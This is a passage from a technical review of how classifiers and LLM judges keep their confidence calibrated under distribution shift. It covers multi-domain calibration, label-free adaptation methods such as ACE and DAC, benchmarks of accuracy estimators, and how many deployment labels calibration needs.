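The distance is between the new domain's inputs and the closest mixture of the known domains' inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single calibrator could achieve on that mixture and the new domain. A developer can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance but needs labels from the new domain to estimate λ.

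The two deployments with identical inputs, where the model was right 1/4 and 3/4 of the time, show why λ matters. If the first is the known domain and the second is the new one, the distance is zero and λ is 1/2. The method works when similar features need similar temperatures in known and new domains. For an LLM judge, a domain might be a type of task, and the judge's reliability on that task would have to be predictable from the features.

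### Calibration in many domains and unreliable features

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use several domains to find out whether a model relies on spurious features, here meaning features whose relation to the label changes between domains. Suppose a classifier gives many patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind the score relate to illness differently at the two hospitals. One such feature could be a mark that technicians put on X-rays.

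If a classifier is calibrated in every domain, its scores mean the same thing in each one. When the domains are hospitals, for example, 90% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at each hospital, so once the score is known, the hospital gives no further information about illness. A score that depended on a spurious feature would usually fail to be calibrated in every domain, but whether it must fail depends on the number of domains.

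A small example shows why two domains can be too few. Half the patients at each hospital are ill. A reliable feature x₁ has a mean of 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with a variance of 1 everywhere. A spurious feature x₂ has means of μ and −μ and a variance of v, which differ between hospitals. The classifier's score is s = x₁ + w × x₂, where w is the weight it puts on the spurious feature. For normally distributed features, the true log-odds of illness given the score are

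2s × (1 + wμ) ÷ (1 + w²v)

The classifier can be calibrated everywhere only if the fraction after 2s is the same at every hospital.

| Hospital | μ | v | Fraction when w = 0 | Fraction when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With w = 1, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at the first two hospitals even though it uses the spurious feature. At both, 90% of patients with a score of 1.1 are ill. At the third hospital the score is useless, and only 50% of patients with a score of 1.1 are ill. Data from the third hospital would have exposed the problem.

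Wald and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. If there are d spurious features and more than 2d domains, a classifier that is calibrated in every domain must put zero weight on all the spurious features. It then stays calibrated in any new domain of the same kind. The theorem has several conditions:

- The features are normally distributed within each class, and the spurious ones are independent of the reliable ones given the label.
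- Each class is equally common in every domain, and the reliable features have the same distribution within each class.
- The domains are in "general position", which rules out special coincidences between their means and variances. Formally, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors formed by Σ_k x + μ_k with an extra entry of 1 must span d + 1 dimensions, where μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance of the spurious features in domain k. Almost all sets of more than 2d domains satisfy this.
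- Calibration is exact, as if the developer had unlimited data from each domain.

The second condition excludes the earlier hospital example in which the disease became rarer. The general theorem also requires many domains. A model with 100 spurious features would need 201. The appendix to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* reduces this to 102 for a simpler case in which the spurious features are independent and equally variable within each domain. The Camelyon17 experiment had four training hospitals, enough for only one spurious feature under the general theorem. Wald and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification.

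Rescaling confidence can't remove a spurious feature. In the example with w = 1, no informative function of the score is calibrated at both the first and third hospitals. Wald and colleagues therefore tested two approaches. Robust isotonic regression adjusts the scores after training by choosing the step function with the lowest Brier score in the worst domain. CLOvE retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain.

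The main results are for accuracy on unseen domains, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration there. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% with ordinary training, 37.2% after robust isotonic regression and 44.2% after CLOvE. On Camelyon17, robust isotonic regression and isotonic regression on pooled data both raised accuracy from 66.7% to about 71%, and CLOvE raised it to 75.8%. But the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs, so the size of these gains is very uncertain.

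### Holding out classes to tune a detector

Without data from other domains, a developer can still make unfamiliar data by withholding part of the training set from the network. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for OOD detectors, which score how unfamiliar an input is. Detection differs from calibration because a detector succeeds if it scores unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones, even if its scores don't indicate how often the model is right.

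Most detectors have settings that developers tune on a chosen OOD set. Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different sets from a standard benchmark and found that performance on the same test data varied so widely that the choice of set changed which detector performed best.

Their alternative is to pick some classes at random, train a new copy of the network without them, and treat images from those classes as OOD data. They repeat this with other random choices, then select the settings that best separate training classes from held-out classes on average. For CIFAR-10, they held out one to five classes, ten times for each number, so they trained 50 networks.

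They compared this with two other synthetic tuning sets: images of pure Gaussian noise, and training images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. The table gives AUROC in percent for a CIFAR-100 network, averaged over six OOD test sets.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise images | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
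| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

The tuning set mattered most for the detectors with the most settings, which can adapt to peculiarities of pure noise. This fits the suggestion that a single temperature should be less sensitive to the chosen OOD set than a whole network is. But ReAct has only one setting, and its AUROC still varied by four points across tuning sets.

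Held-out classes also resemble some kinds of unfamiliar data more than others. On ImageNet, PLF scored higher on OOD images similar to the training data when tuned on held-out classes (78.1%) than when tuned on the benchmark's own OOD set (76.8%). On very different images, it scored lower when tuned on held-out classes (91.9%, compared with 95.3%). This is consistent with classes from the same collection mostly representing unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

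Mondal and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Held-out classes could serve as unrelated OOD data for temperature scaling. But the logits would come from networks trained on fewer classes, and the best temperature for those networks might not suit the deployed network.

### Which shifts the guarantees cover

Some methods offer a guarantee for every deployment in a defined family. The families differ, and so does what the guarantee promises.

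| What the fitted model satisfies | Deployments covered | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration in each known domain | Any mixture of those domains | Calibration |
| Best worst-case accuracy over a range of class proportions | Those proportions, with the inputs in each class unchanged | A minimum accuracy |
| Multicalibration over functions of the input | Covariate shifts whose weights are close to one of the functions | Calibration, with a small error |
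| Multicalibration over functions of the input and label | Shifts that those functions describe, including changes in P(Y\|X) | Little room for improvement by adjusting the outputs |

The guarantee for mixtures follows from the definition of calibration. If answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time in each domain, they are right 80% of the time in any mixture of those domains, so the developer doesn't need to know the proportions. The guarantee doesn't cover a new hospital that isn't a mixture of the known ones.

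**Class proportions.** Distributionally robust fitting optimises for the worst case within a set of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) uses the set of all class proportions within a chosen distance δ of a reference mix, and adjusts a trained model's outputs to maximise the lowest accuracy over that set. The earlier hospital classifier is right on 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80% when half the patients are sick. If δ allows the share of sick patients to range from 30% to 70%, its accuracy is lowest at 30%, where it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 76%. With no limit on δ, the worst case is a hospital with only healthy patients, where accuracy is 70%.

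This guarantee covers only label shift. A new scanner that makes sick patients harder to recognise would change the 90% figure, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Because the method optimises accuracy, its confidence may also be badly calibrated.

**Covariate shift.** Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups or, more generally, under many ways of weighting the inputs. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 90% of young patients and 50% of old ones. It is perfectly calibrated when there are equal numbers of each. If 80% of patients in deployment are old, its accuracy falls to 58% and its calibration error is 0.12. A model that is multicalibrated for age would give a confidence of 0.9 for young patients and 0.5 for old ones, and would stay calibrated for any mix of ages as long as its accuracy within each group did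 not change.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a theorem for the general case. The key step applies importance weighting to the error y − f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Under covariate shift, the average error in deployment equals the average of w(x) × (y − f(x)) over in-distribution data, where w(x) is the importance weight. Multicalibration makes this weighted average zero for every weighting function in a chosen class, so the average error in deployment is zero if w belongs to that class. Otherwise, the size of the average error is at most the root-mean-square difference between w and the nearest function in the class, because y − f(x) is always between −1 and 1.

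The developer therefore doesn't need to know w when fitting the model. But the class must contain something close to w, and the usual requirements of importance weighting still apply. Age groups give no protection if the deployment patients differ in some other way that affects accuracy.

**Changes in the relation between inputs and labels.** *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to functions that depend on the label as well as the input, which can describe deployments where P(Y|X) changes. The paper proves that a model approximately multicalibrated over these functions performs nearly as well, in each deployment they describe, as any adjustment of its outputs could. It also proves that this condition is equivalent to a form of invariance, similar to the requirement of Wald and colleagues that a score mean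 the same thing in every domain.

Such a model may not exist. In the two deployments with identical inputs, no single confidence is close to both 1/4 and 3/4. If the chosen functions are broad enough to describe both deployments, every model violates the condition, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A developer can get a useful guarantee only by leaving some possible shifts out of the family, and cannot tell from the known domains' data whether deployment will involve one of the shifts left out.

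## Adapting to deployment inputs without labels

A developer can't predict from known domains which shift deployment will bring, but unlabelled deployment inputs are often plentiful and may give some indication. Several methods use these inputs to adjust the model's confidence. Afrin and Shihab proved that unlabelled inputs alone can't guarantee calibration, so each method needs an assumption in place of the labels, usually that the model's confidence or internal features change when its accuracy does.

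That assumption can fail. Suppose a model grades breast density from mammograms with 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence. Radiologists then adopt a stricter definition of the highest grade. The scans look the same as before, so the model gives the same grades with the same confidence, but only 60% of its grades now match the radiologists'. Its average confidence should fall to 60%, but nothing in the scans indicates this.

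### Mixing an easy calibrator with a hard one

Zou and colleagues argue that the best temperature depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the calibration set. Their adaptive calibrator ensemble (ACE) therefore fits one calibrator on easy data and another on hard data, then mixes them to suit the deployment inputs:

1. Use the labelled in-distribution calibration set as the easy set.
2. Build the hard set from the same images. Keep every image that the model got wrong, and add one randomly chosen right answer for every ten wrong ones. Accuracy on this set is 1/11, or 9.1%.
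3. Fit a calibrator on each set.
4. Run the model on the unlabelled deployment inputs and compute α, their average confidence divided by the average confidence on the easy set.
5. For each deployment input, add α times the logits from the easy calibrator to (1 − α) times the logits from the hard one.

With temperature scaling, this amounts to using a single temperature T, where 1/T = α/T_easy + (1 − α)/T_hard. If T_easy is 1.25, T_hard is 5 and α is 0.7, then 1/T = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so T is about 1.61.

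ACE needs no chosen OOD set, because its hard set contains only in-distribution images. It relies instead on the assumptions that average confidence falls along with accuracy, and that the deployment data are harder than the easy set but easier than the hard one. Zou and colleagues give no derivation for the α formula and describe the design as intuitive.

The ACE experiments used ImageNet classifiers, with 25,000 images in the easy set and 5,885 in the hard one. The table gives ECE in percent for a ResNet-152, with the values of α from the *Supplementary Material for Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*. Spline calibration, the second method in the table, fits a smooth curve that maps confidence to accuracy.

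| Test images | α | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With ACE | Spline | With ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, version A | 0.92 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| New photographs, version B | 0.97 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| New photographs, version C | 0.99 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Sketches | 0.64 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.71 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
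| ImageNet-A | 0.68 | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 | 45.4 | 31.1 |

ACE helped most on sketches and renditions, where the model's confidence fell sharply. The gain was smaller on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where ECE fell from 4.8% to 4.0% with temperature scaling. ACE left calibration almost unchanged on ordinary ImageNet photographs because α was 0.99.

ImageNet-A shows the weakness of using confidence to measure difficulty. Its photographs were so hard that the uncalibrated model's ECE was nearly three times as high as on renditions, yet α was almost the same for both. ACE therefore applied nearly the same correction to both, and ECE on ImageNet-A stayed above 30%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help when confidence is a poor guide to the shift, as in adversarial attacks.

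These figures compare ACE with tuning on noisy images, on artificially corrupted photographs. They show ECE in percent for temperature scaling at each level of corruption.

| Calibrator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on clean images | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Fitted on noisy images | 9.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

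ACE matched noise tuning on the most corrupted images and avoided noise tuning's large error on the mildly corrupted ones. It was slightly worse than the clean-data calibrator at corruption levels 1 and 2, although the supplement describes it as an improvement at every level.

The developer still has to choose how hard the hard set should be. Zou and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers per right answer from 0.5 to 15 and found a different best value for each test set. Harder sets helped slightly on ImageNet-A but hurt on sketches and on version A of the new photographs. They chose ten because it generally worked well, but they needed labelled test data to judge that. For corrupted CIFAR-10 they used nine, which makes accuracy on the hard set equal to guessing among ten classes. Calibration stayed fairly stable when they shrank both sets.

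In the mammogram example, average confidence is the same before and after the definition changes, so α is 1. ACE therefore returns the old calibrator, which is now 20 points too confident.

### Measuring distance from the training data

ACE computes one α for a whole set of inputs. If half the deployment images are clean photographs and half are sketches, both halves get the same temperature. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, instead give each input its own temperature, based on how far it lies from the training data. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), needs no OOD set and no collection of deployment inputs:

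1. Run the training images through the network and save their features at several layers, such as after each block.
2. For a new input, find the distance at each layer to its k-th nearest training image. Tomani and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet they used k = 10 and searched only 1% of the training images.
3. Compute the temperature T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L, where s₁, …, s_L are the distances at the L layers.
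4. Divide the logits by T(x), then apply an ordinary calibrator if desired.

The developer fits the weights on the usual in-distribution calibration set by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. The layer weights w₁ to w_L can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature.

Suppose w₀ is 0.5 and a single layer has a weight of 2. An input at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.1, and one at distance 0.8 gets 2.1. With two classes and a logit margin of 4 for both inputs, their confidences are 0.97 and 0.87. In contrast, energy-based scaling gives very strange inputs the same temperature as in-distribution inputs.

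DAC assumes that errors become more common with distance from the training data, and that the relation between distance and error found among in-distribution images still holds at much greater distances. The calibration set may contain few distant images for checking the second assumption.

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on twelve networks, averaging ECE over clean images and five levels of corruption. Adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered ECE for all twelve, from 7.3% to 6.1% on average. The gains varied a lot, with ECE falling from 11.5% to 6.5% for one CIFAR-100 network but only from 8.81% to 8.79% for an ImageNet network. Across five calibrators and twelve networks, DAC lowered ECE in 59 of 60 combinations and raised it from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. For a vision transformer, temperature scaling alone raised ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and adding DAC brought it back to 3.8%.

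DAC put no significant weight on the logits, which suggests that earlier layers contain information that ordinary calibrators don't use. Still, the distances did little to separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of objects in unrelated classes. Adding DAC to temperature scaling raised AUROC from 84.9% to 85.5%.

All the shifted images in these tests had artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues later added DAC to several calibrators and tested them on natural shifts. DAC helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners. It worsened calibration on tissue slides from new hospitals when added to energy-based scaling and to a method that combines isotonic regression with temperature scaling. It had little effect on chest X-rays or on the two datasets with new subtypes of familiar classes.

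One possible reason is that corruption moves an image's features away from the training data, while the features of a new dog breed may be close to those of breeds the model was trained on. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this explanation. Distance does not help with the regraded mammograms, because the scans are exactly as close to the training data as before, so DAC leaves their confidence unchanged.

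### Predicting temperatures from a set's confidence scores

Wang, Chen and Su (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, learn how the best temperature varies with the pattern of confidence scores in a dataset. They create many labelled practice sets by applying geometric and colour changes to the in-distribution calibration images. Two small networks then learn to predict temperatures for each set:

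1. Group the images by predicted class, and divide each group into low, medium and high confidence. Record the average and variance of the model's probabilities in each subgroup. For ten classes this gives 300 averages and 300 variances.
2. Train the first network to turn these numbers into one temperature per predicted class.
3. Regroup the images into ten levels of confidence, and train the second network to give each level a temperature of its own. This correction follows the first one.
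4. In deployment, compute the same statistics from the unlabelled inputs and apply the predicted temperatures.

The networks learn by minimising ECE over the practice sets. The method resembles multi-domain temperature scaling, but its temperatures depend on the statistics of the whole deployment set as well as each input's predicted class and confidence. It assumes that datasets with similar confidence statistics need similar temperatures, and that the artificial changes cover the patterns that will appear in deployment.

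The table gives ECE in percent for some of the tests. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Test data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling, clean data | Temperature scaling, noisy data | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | 22.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | 11.9 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
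| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected photographs | 6.1 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | The new photographs, corrupted | 37.6 | 27.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Corrupted photographs | 21.7 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The method did well on both the new photographs and their corrupted versions, unlike any single temperature in the table. It clearly lost on house numbers, where the fixed difficulty of the noisy calibration set may have happened to suit the test.

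Small differences between these results mean little, because Wang and colleagues report different results for the same full method in their ablation. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, the method's ECE is 3.2% in the ablation instead of 6.3%.

A flexible predictor can't adapt to a change in the radiologists' definition any better than ACE can. The confidence statistics stay the same, so the predicted temperatures do too.

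### Estimating accuracy and matching it

As an alternative to ACE, Zou and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy in deployment and corrected its confidence to match. They assumed that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If a model has 79% accuracy and 80% average confidence on in-distribution data, and its average confidence drops to 60% in deployment, the estimated accuracy is 59%. The developer then uses in-distribution images to build a calibration set on which the model has that accuracy, and fits one calibrator to it. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, this cut the ECE of spline calibration from 11.5% to 5.8%, while ACE cut it to 4.8%.

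*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* uses two other estimators in a correction called STAC, which is meant for models that classify the nodes of a graph:

- Thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold on in-distribution data so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 80%, then 80% of answers lie above the threshold. If only 65% do so in deployment, the estimated accuracy is 65%.
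- Agreement under perturbation runs the model several times with small changes to the graph and its features. The estimated accuracy is the average rate at which pairs of runs give the same answer.

STAC takes the lower of the two accuracy estimates and picks the temperature at which average confidence equals it, so the correction depends only on that estimate. According to the paper's theory, a single temperature is enough when the shift affects all nodes alike.

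In a simulation, STAC reduced ECE from 0.203 to 0.100. The table shows its results on five real graphs with noise added to their node features. The "best temperature" is fitted with deployment labels.

| Graph | Uncalibrated | Temperature from source data | STAC | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
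| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC did worse than no correction on all five graphs. The fault lay in the accuracy estimates rather than the use of a single temperature, since the right temperature works well on every graph (last column). On amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 81% and the true accuracy was 38%. Setting average confidence to match that estimate forces a calibration error of at least 0.43, which is almost exactly the error STAC produced.

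Such estimators would fail on the regraded mammograms in the same way. The share of answers above the threshold and the agreement between runs do not change, so the estimated accuracy remains 80%.

### How well accuracy estimators work

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free accuracy estimators in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracy. A value of 1 means the estimator ordered the models perfectly, and a negative value means it tended to put the worse models first.

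The table includes three of the ten estimators. Zou and colleagues' alternative to ACE is based on "confidence drop". "Agreement" here is between different models, not between runs of one model as in STAC. The last column shows how many of all ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7.

| Test data | Confidence drop | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
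| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Severely corrupted ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men (CelebA) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The estimators worked best on artificial corruptions, the kind of shift researchers had most often tested them on. No estimator was reliable across all 29 datasets.

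Even a high correlation is not enough for calibration. An estimator that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points ranks the models perfectly, but matching confidence to its estimates produces a calibration error of at least 0.20. The benchmark also compares many models on one dataset, whereas a developer usually has one model and wants to know how its accuracy changes between datasets. The results are therefore a reason for caution about these estimators, but they don't show how large the calibration error would be.

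The contrast between NICO++ and the last two rows may reflect how much the relation between input and answer changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimators succeed on NICO++ because its shift mostly changes the images and leaves that relation largely intact. In CelebA, by contrast, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women. Shown a blond man, such a model may answer "not blond" with high confidence. Photographs of men are common in the training data, so neither the image nor the confidence gives much sign of the error.

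To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues applied five estimators separately to each class of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. As in CelebA, each group contained a single class, but the PACS groups had no strong misleading association like the one in CelebA. The average correlation for each class was between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their view that misleading associations cause the failures, although PACS is only one comparison dataset. The CelebA figures are also noisy, because they come from 30 models and 180 test photographs.

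On the chest X-rays, the correlation of −0.75 means that the models whose confidence fell least tended to be the least accurate. A correction based on that drop would therefore tend to lower confidence least for the models that were wrong most often.

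## What a few labels from deployment add

Every label-free method missed the radiologists' new definition in the mammogram example. Fifty newly graded scans would reveal it, because the model would match about 30 of the radiologists' grades while its confidence implied 40. For LLM judges, Afrin and Shihab compared the benefit of a small number of such labels with that of a larger number from other kinds of task.

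### Sixteen labels against transferred calibrators

A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions in each of eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, multi-step yes-or-no questions, summaries, code and common misconceptions. Eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judged its answers. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and Qwen's answer, then stated the probability that Qwen's answer was right.

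Afrin and Shihab split the questions in each domain into a set of 24 and a set of 16. They fitted a calibrator on the 24 from a source domain and tested it on the 24 from a different domain, which stood in for deployment. The other 16 questions from that second domain supplied the labels a developer might collect in deployment. Eight judges, each tested on 56 ordered pairs of domains, give 448 transfers. Four more judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, add 224, and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the main test on answers by a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, adds another 448, for a total of 1,176.

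The table shows the main 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which calibration gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw confidence.

| Calibrator | Labels used | Change in Brier score (95% interval) | Harm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source domain | 24 | −0.052 (−0.149 to 0.005) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.48) |
| Isotonic regression, source domain | 24 | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.46) |
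| Temperature, source domain | 24 | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.26) |
| Temperature, all seven other domains | 168 | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.37) |
| Platt scaling, deployment domain | 16 | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.31) |
| Temperature, deployment domain | 16 | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.24) |

Sixteen deployment labels did slightly better than 168 labels from elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab computed the intervals by resampling judges and domains, and the intervals are wide because there were only eight of each. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the questions, the deployment temperature was best or tied for best every time, and its harm rate never exceeded 0.16.

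The harm rates of 0.09 and 0.17 are based on fewer distinct cases than there are transfers. A temperature fitted on the deployment domain, or on all the other domains together, doesn't depend on a single source domain, so there are only 64 distinct results, one for each pair of judge and deployment domain. The two rates correspond to 6 and 11 of these results.

A judge that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The average raw Brier score was 0.414, so this would be an improvement of 0.164 without any labels. That is about the same as the improvement from the pooled temperature and 0.007 less than from the deployment temperature. Most of the improvement for these judges must therefore come from making extreme confidence scores less extreme. Unlike a constant 0.5, temperature scaling keeps the judge's ranking of answers, though that ranking was weak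 (an AUROC of 0.61).

### Why one parameter transfers better than two

Platt scaling can turn any stated confidence into any other, so it can learn the share of answers that are right in the source domain, which may be very different in deployment. Temperature scaling learns less about this share because it can't move a stated confidence across one half.

Suppose a judge gives every answer a score of 0.9, and 25% of the answers in the source domain are right. Platt scaling lowers the score to 0.25, but temperature scaling lowers it only to about 0.5. The table gives the Brier scores in three deployment domains.

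| Right answers in deployment | Raw confidence, 0.9 | Temperature scaling, 0.5 | Platt scaling, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Platt scaling is better when deployment resembles the source and much worse when most answers are right. Temperature scaling also does harm in the last row, but only to a limited extent.

Something close to this happened in the experiment, where the slope fell below 0.01 in 20.3% of the Platt calibrators fitted on a source domain. Those calibrators gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. Afrin and Shihab attribute the low slopes to source domains where the judged answers were almost all right or almost all wrong, which is more likely with only 24 questions. On a new domain, such a calibrator gives every answer a confidence close to the old domain's accuracy.

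### A second answer generator and stronger judges

The methods ranked similarly on Llama-3.2-1B's answers. Source-fitted Platt scaling changed the Brier score by −0.058 with a harm rate of 0.24, and source-fitted temperature scaling changed it by −0.143 with a harm rate of 0.08. The pooled temperature changed it by −0.152 with a harm rate of 0.09, and the temperature from 16 deployment labels by −0.155 with a harm rate of 0.05. Deployment labels therefore improved the Brier score by only 0.003 more than the pooled temperature did.

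Deployment labels mattered more for better judges.

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change, source-fitted Platt scaling | Change, Platt scaling with 16 deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

Source-fitted Platt scaling made the four larger open models worse in 55% of transfers. Deployment labels still helped, and moving every score to 0.5 can't explain the improvement, because that would improve the four models by only 0.049 and make Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse by 0.018. The main experiment's open models are small, so these rows are probably a better guide to current judges. But Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive, and the last row comes from one model tested on 24 questions per domain.

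The 16 labels are also useful as a diagnostic, because the judge's raw Brier score on them helped predict its Brier score after calibration for both answer generators. The accuracy gap between domains did not help predict it for both generators.

### Why certification needs many more labels

A calibrator that helps on average may still fail for a particular judge and domain, and 16 labels are too few to tell whether it does. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 16 answers with confidence 0.8 will get between 10 and 16 of them right 97% of the time. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) illustrates the same problem with samples of ten, where a perfectly calibrated model can look clearly overconfident or underconfident by chance.

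Afrin and Shihab derive a certificate of failure, a rule for rejecting a transferred calibrator whose calibration error in deployment exceeds a chosen tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection. The rule relies on the earlier bound that calibration error is at least the gap between accuracy and average confidence. They estimate this gap from labelled samples, subtract an allowance for sampling error, and reject the calibrator if the result still exceeds the tolerance.

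The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1,

P(sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With K candidate calibrators, the certificate needs K + 1 averages in each domain: the accuracy, and the average confidence under each calibrator. That makes 2(K + 1) averages across the source and deployment domains. The chance that at least one is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, 4(K + 1) exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives

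n = log(4(K + 1) ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The paper uses K = 6 and δ = 0.05, so the logarithm is log 560 = 6.33. For ε = 0.05, this gives 6.33 ÷ 0.005, or 1,266 labels per domain. The number is high mainly because n grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Checking several calibrators at once matters less, since a single average would still need 738.

The certificate also subtracts this error more than once, because it derives the deployment error from three differences between averages. With equal samples from both domains, it subtracts 6ε in total. Afrin and Shihab built artificial populations from the real judge scores to test how often the certificate detects a calibration error above 0.10.

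| Labels per domain | ε | Total allowance, 6ε | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 12.8% |

The certificate rejected nothing in the real data. With 16 labels it could not have rejected anything, because the allowance is 2.67 and the gap between two averages cannot exceed 1.

A more direct test, which compares accuracy with average confidence in deployment and leaves out the source domain, would need fewer labels. Its allowance is 2ε, which is 0.11 with 1,024 labels but still 0.89 with 16. By the triangle inequality, the direct bound is never lower than the published one, so the 12.8% understates what 1,024 labels could detect. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible distribution. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that tests built on such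 inequalities often lose power, and offers a second test that relies on a large-sample approximation.

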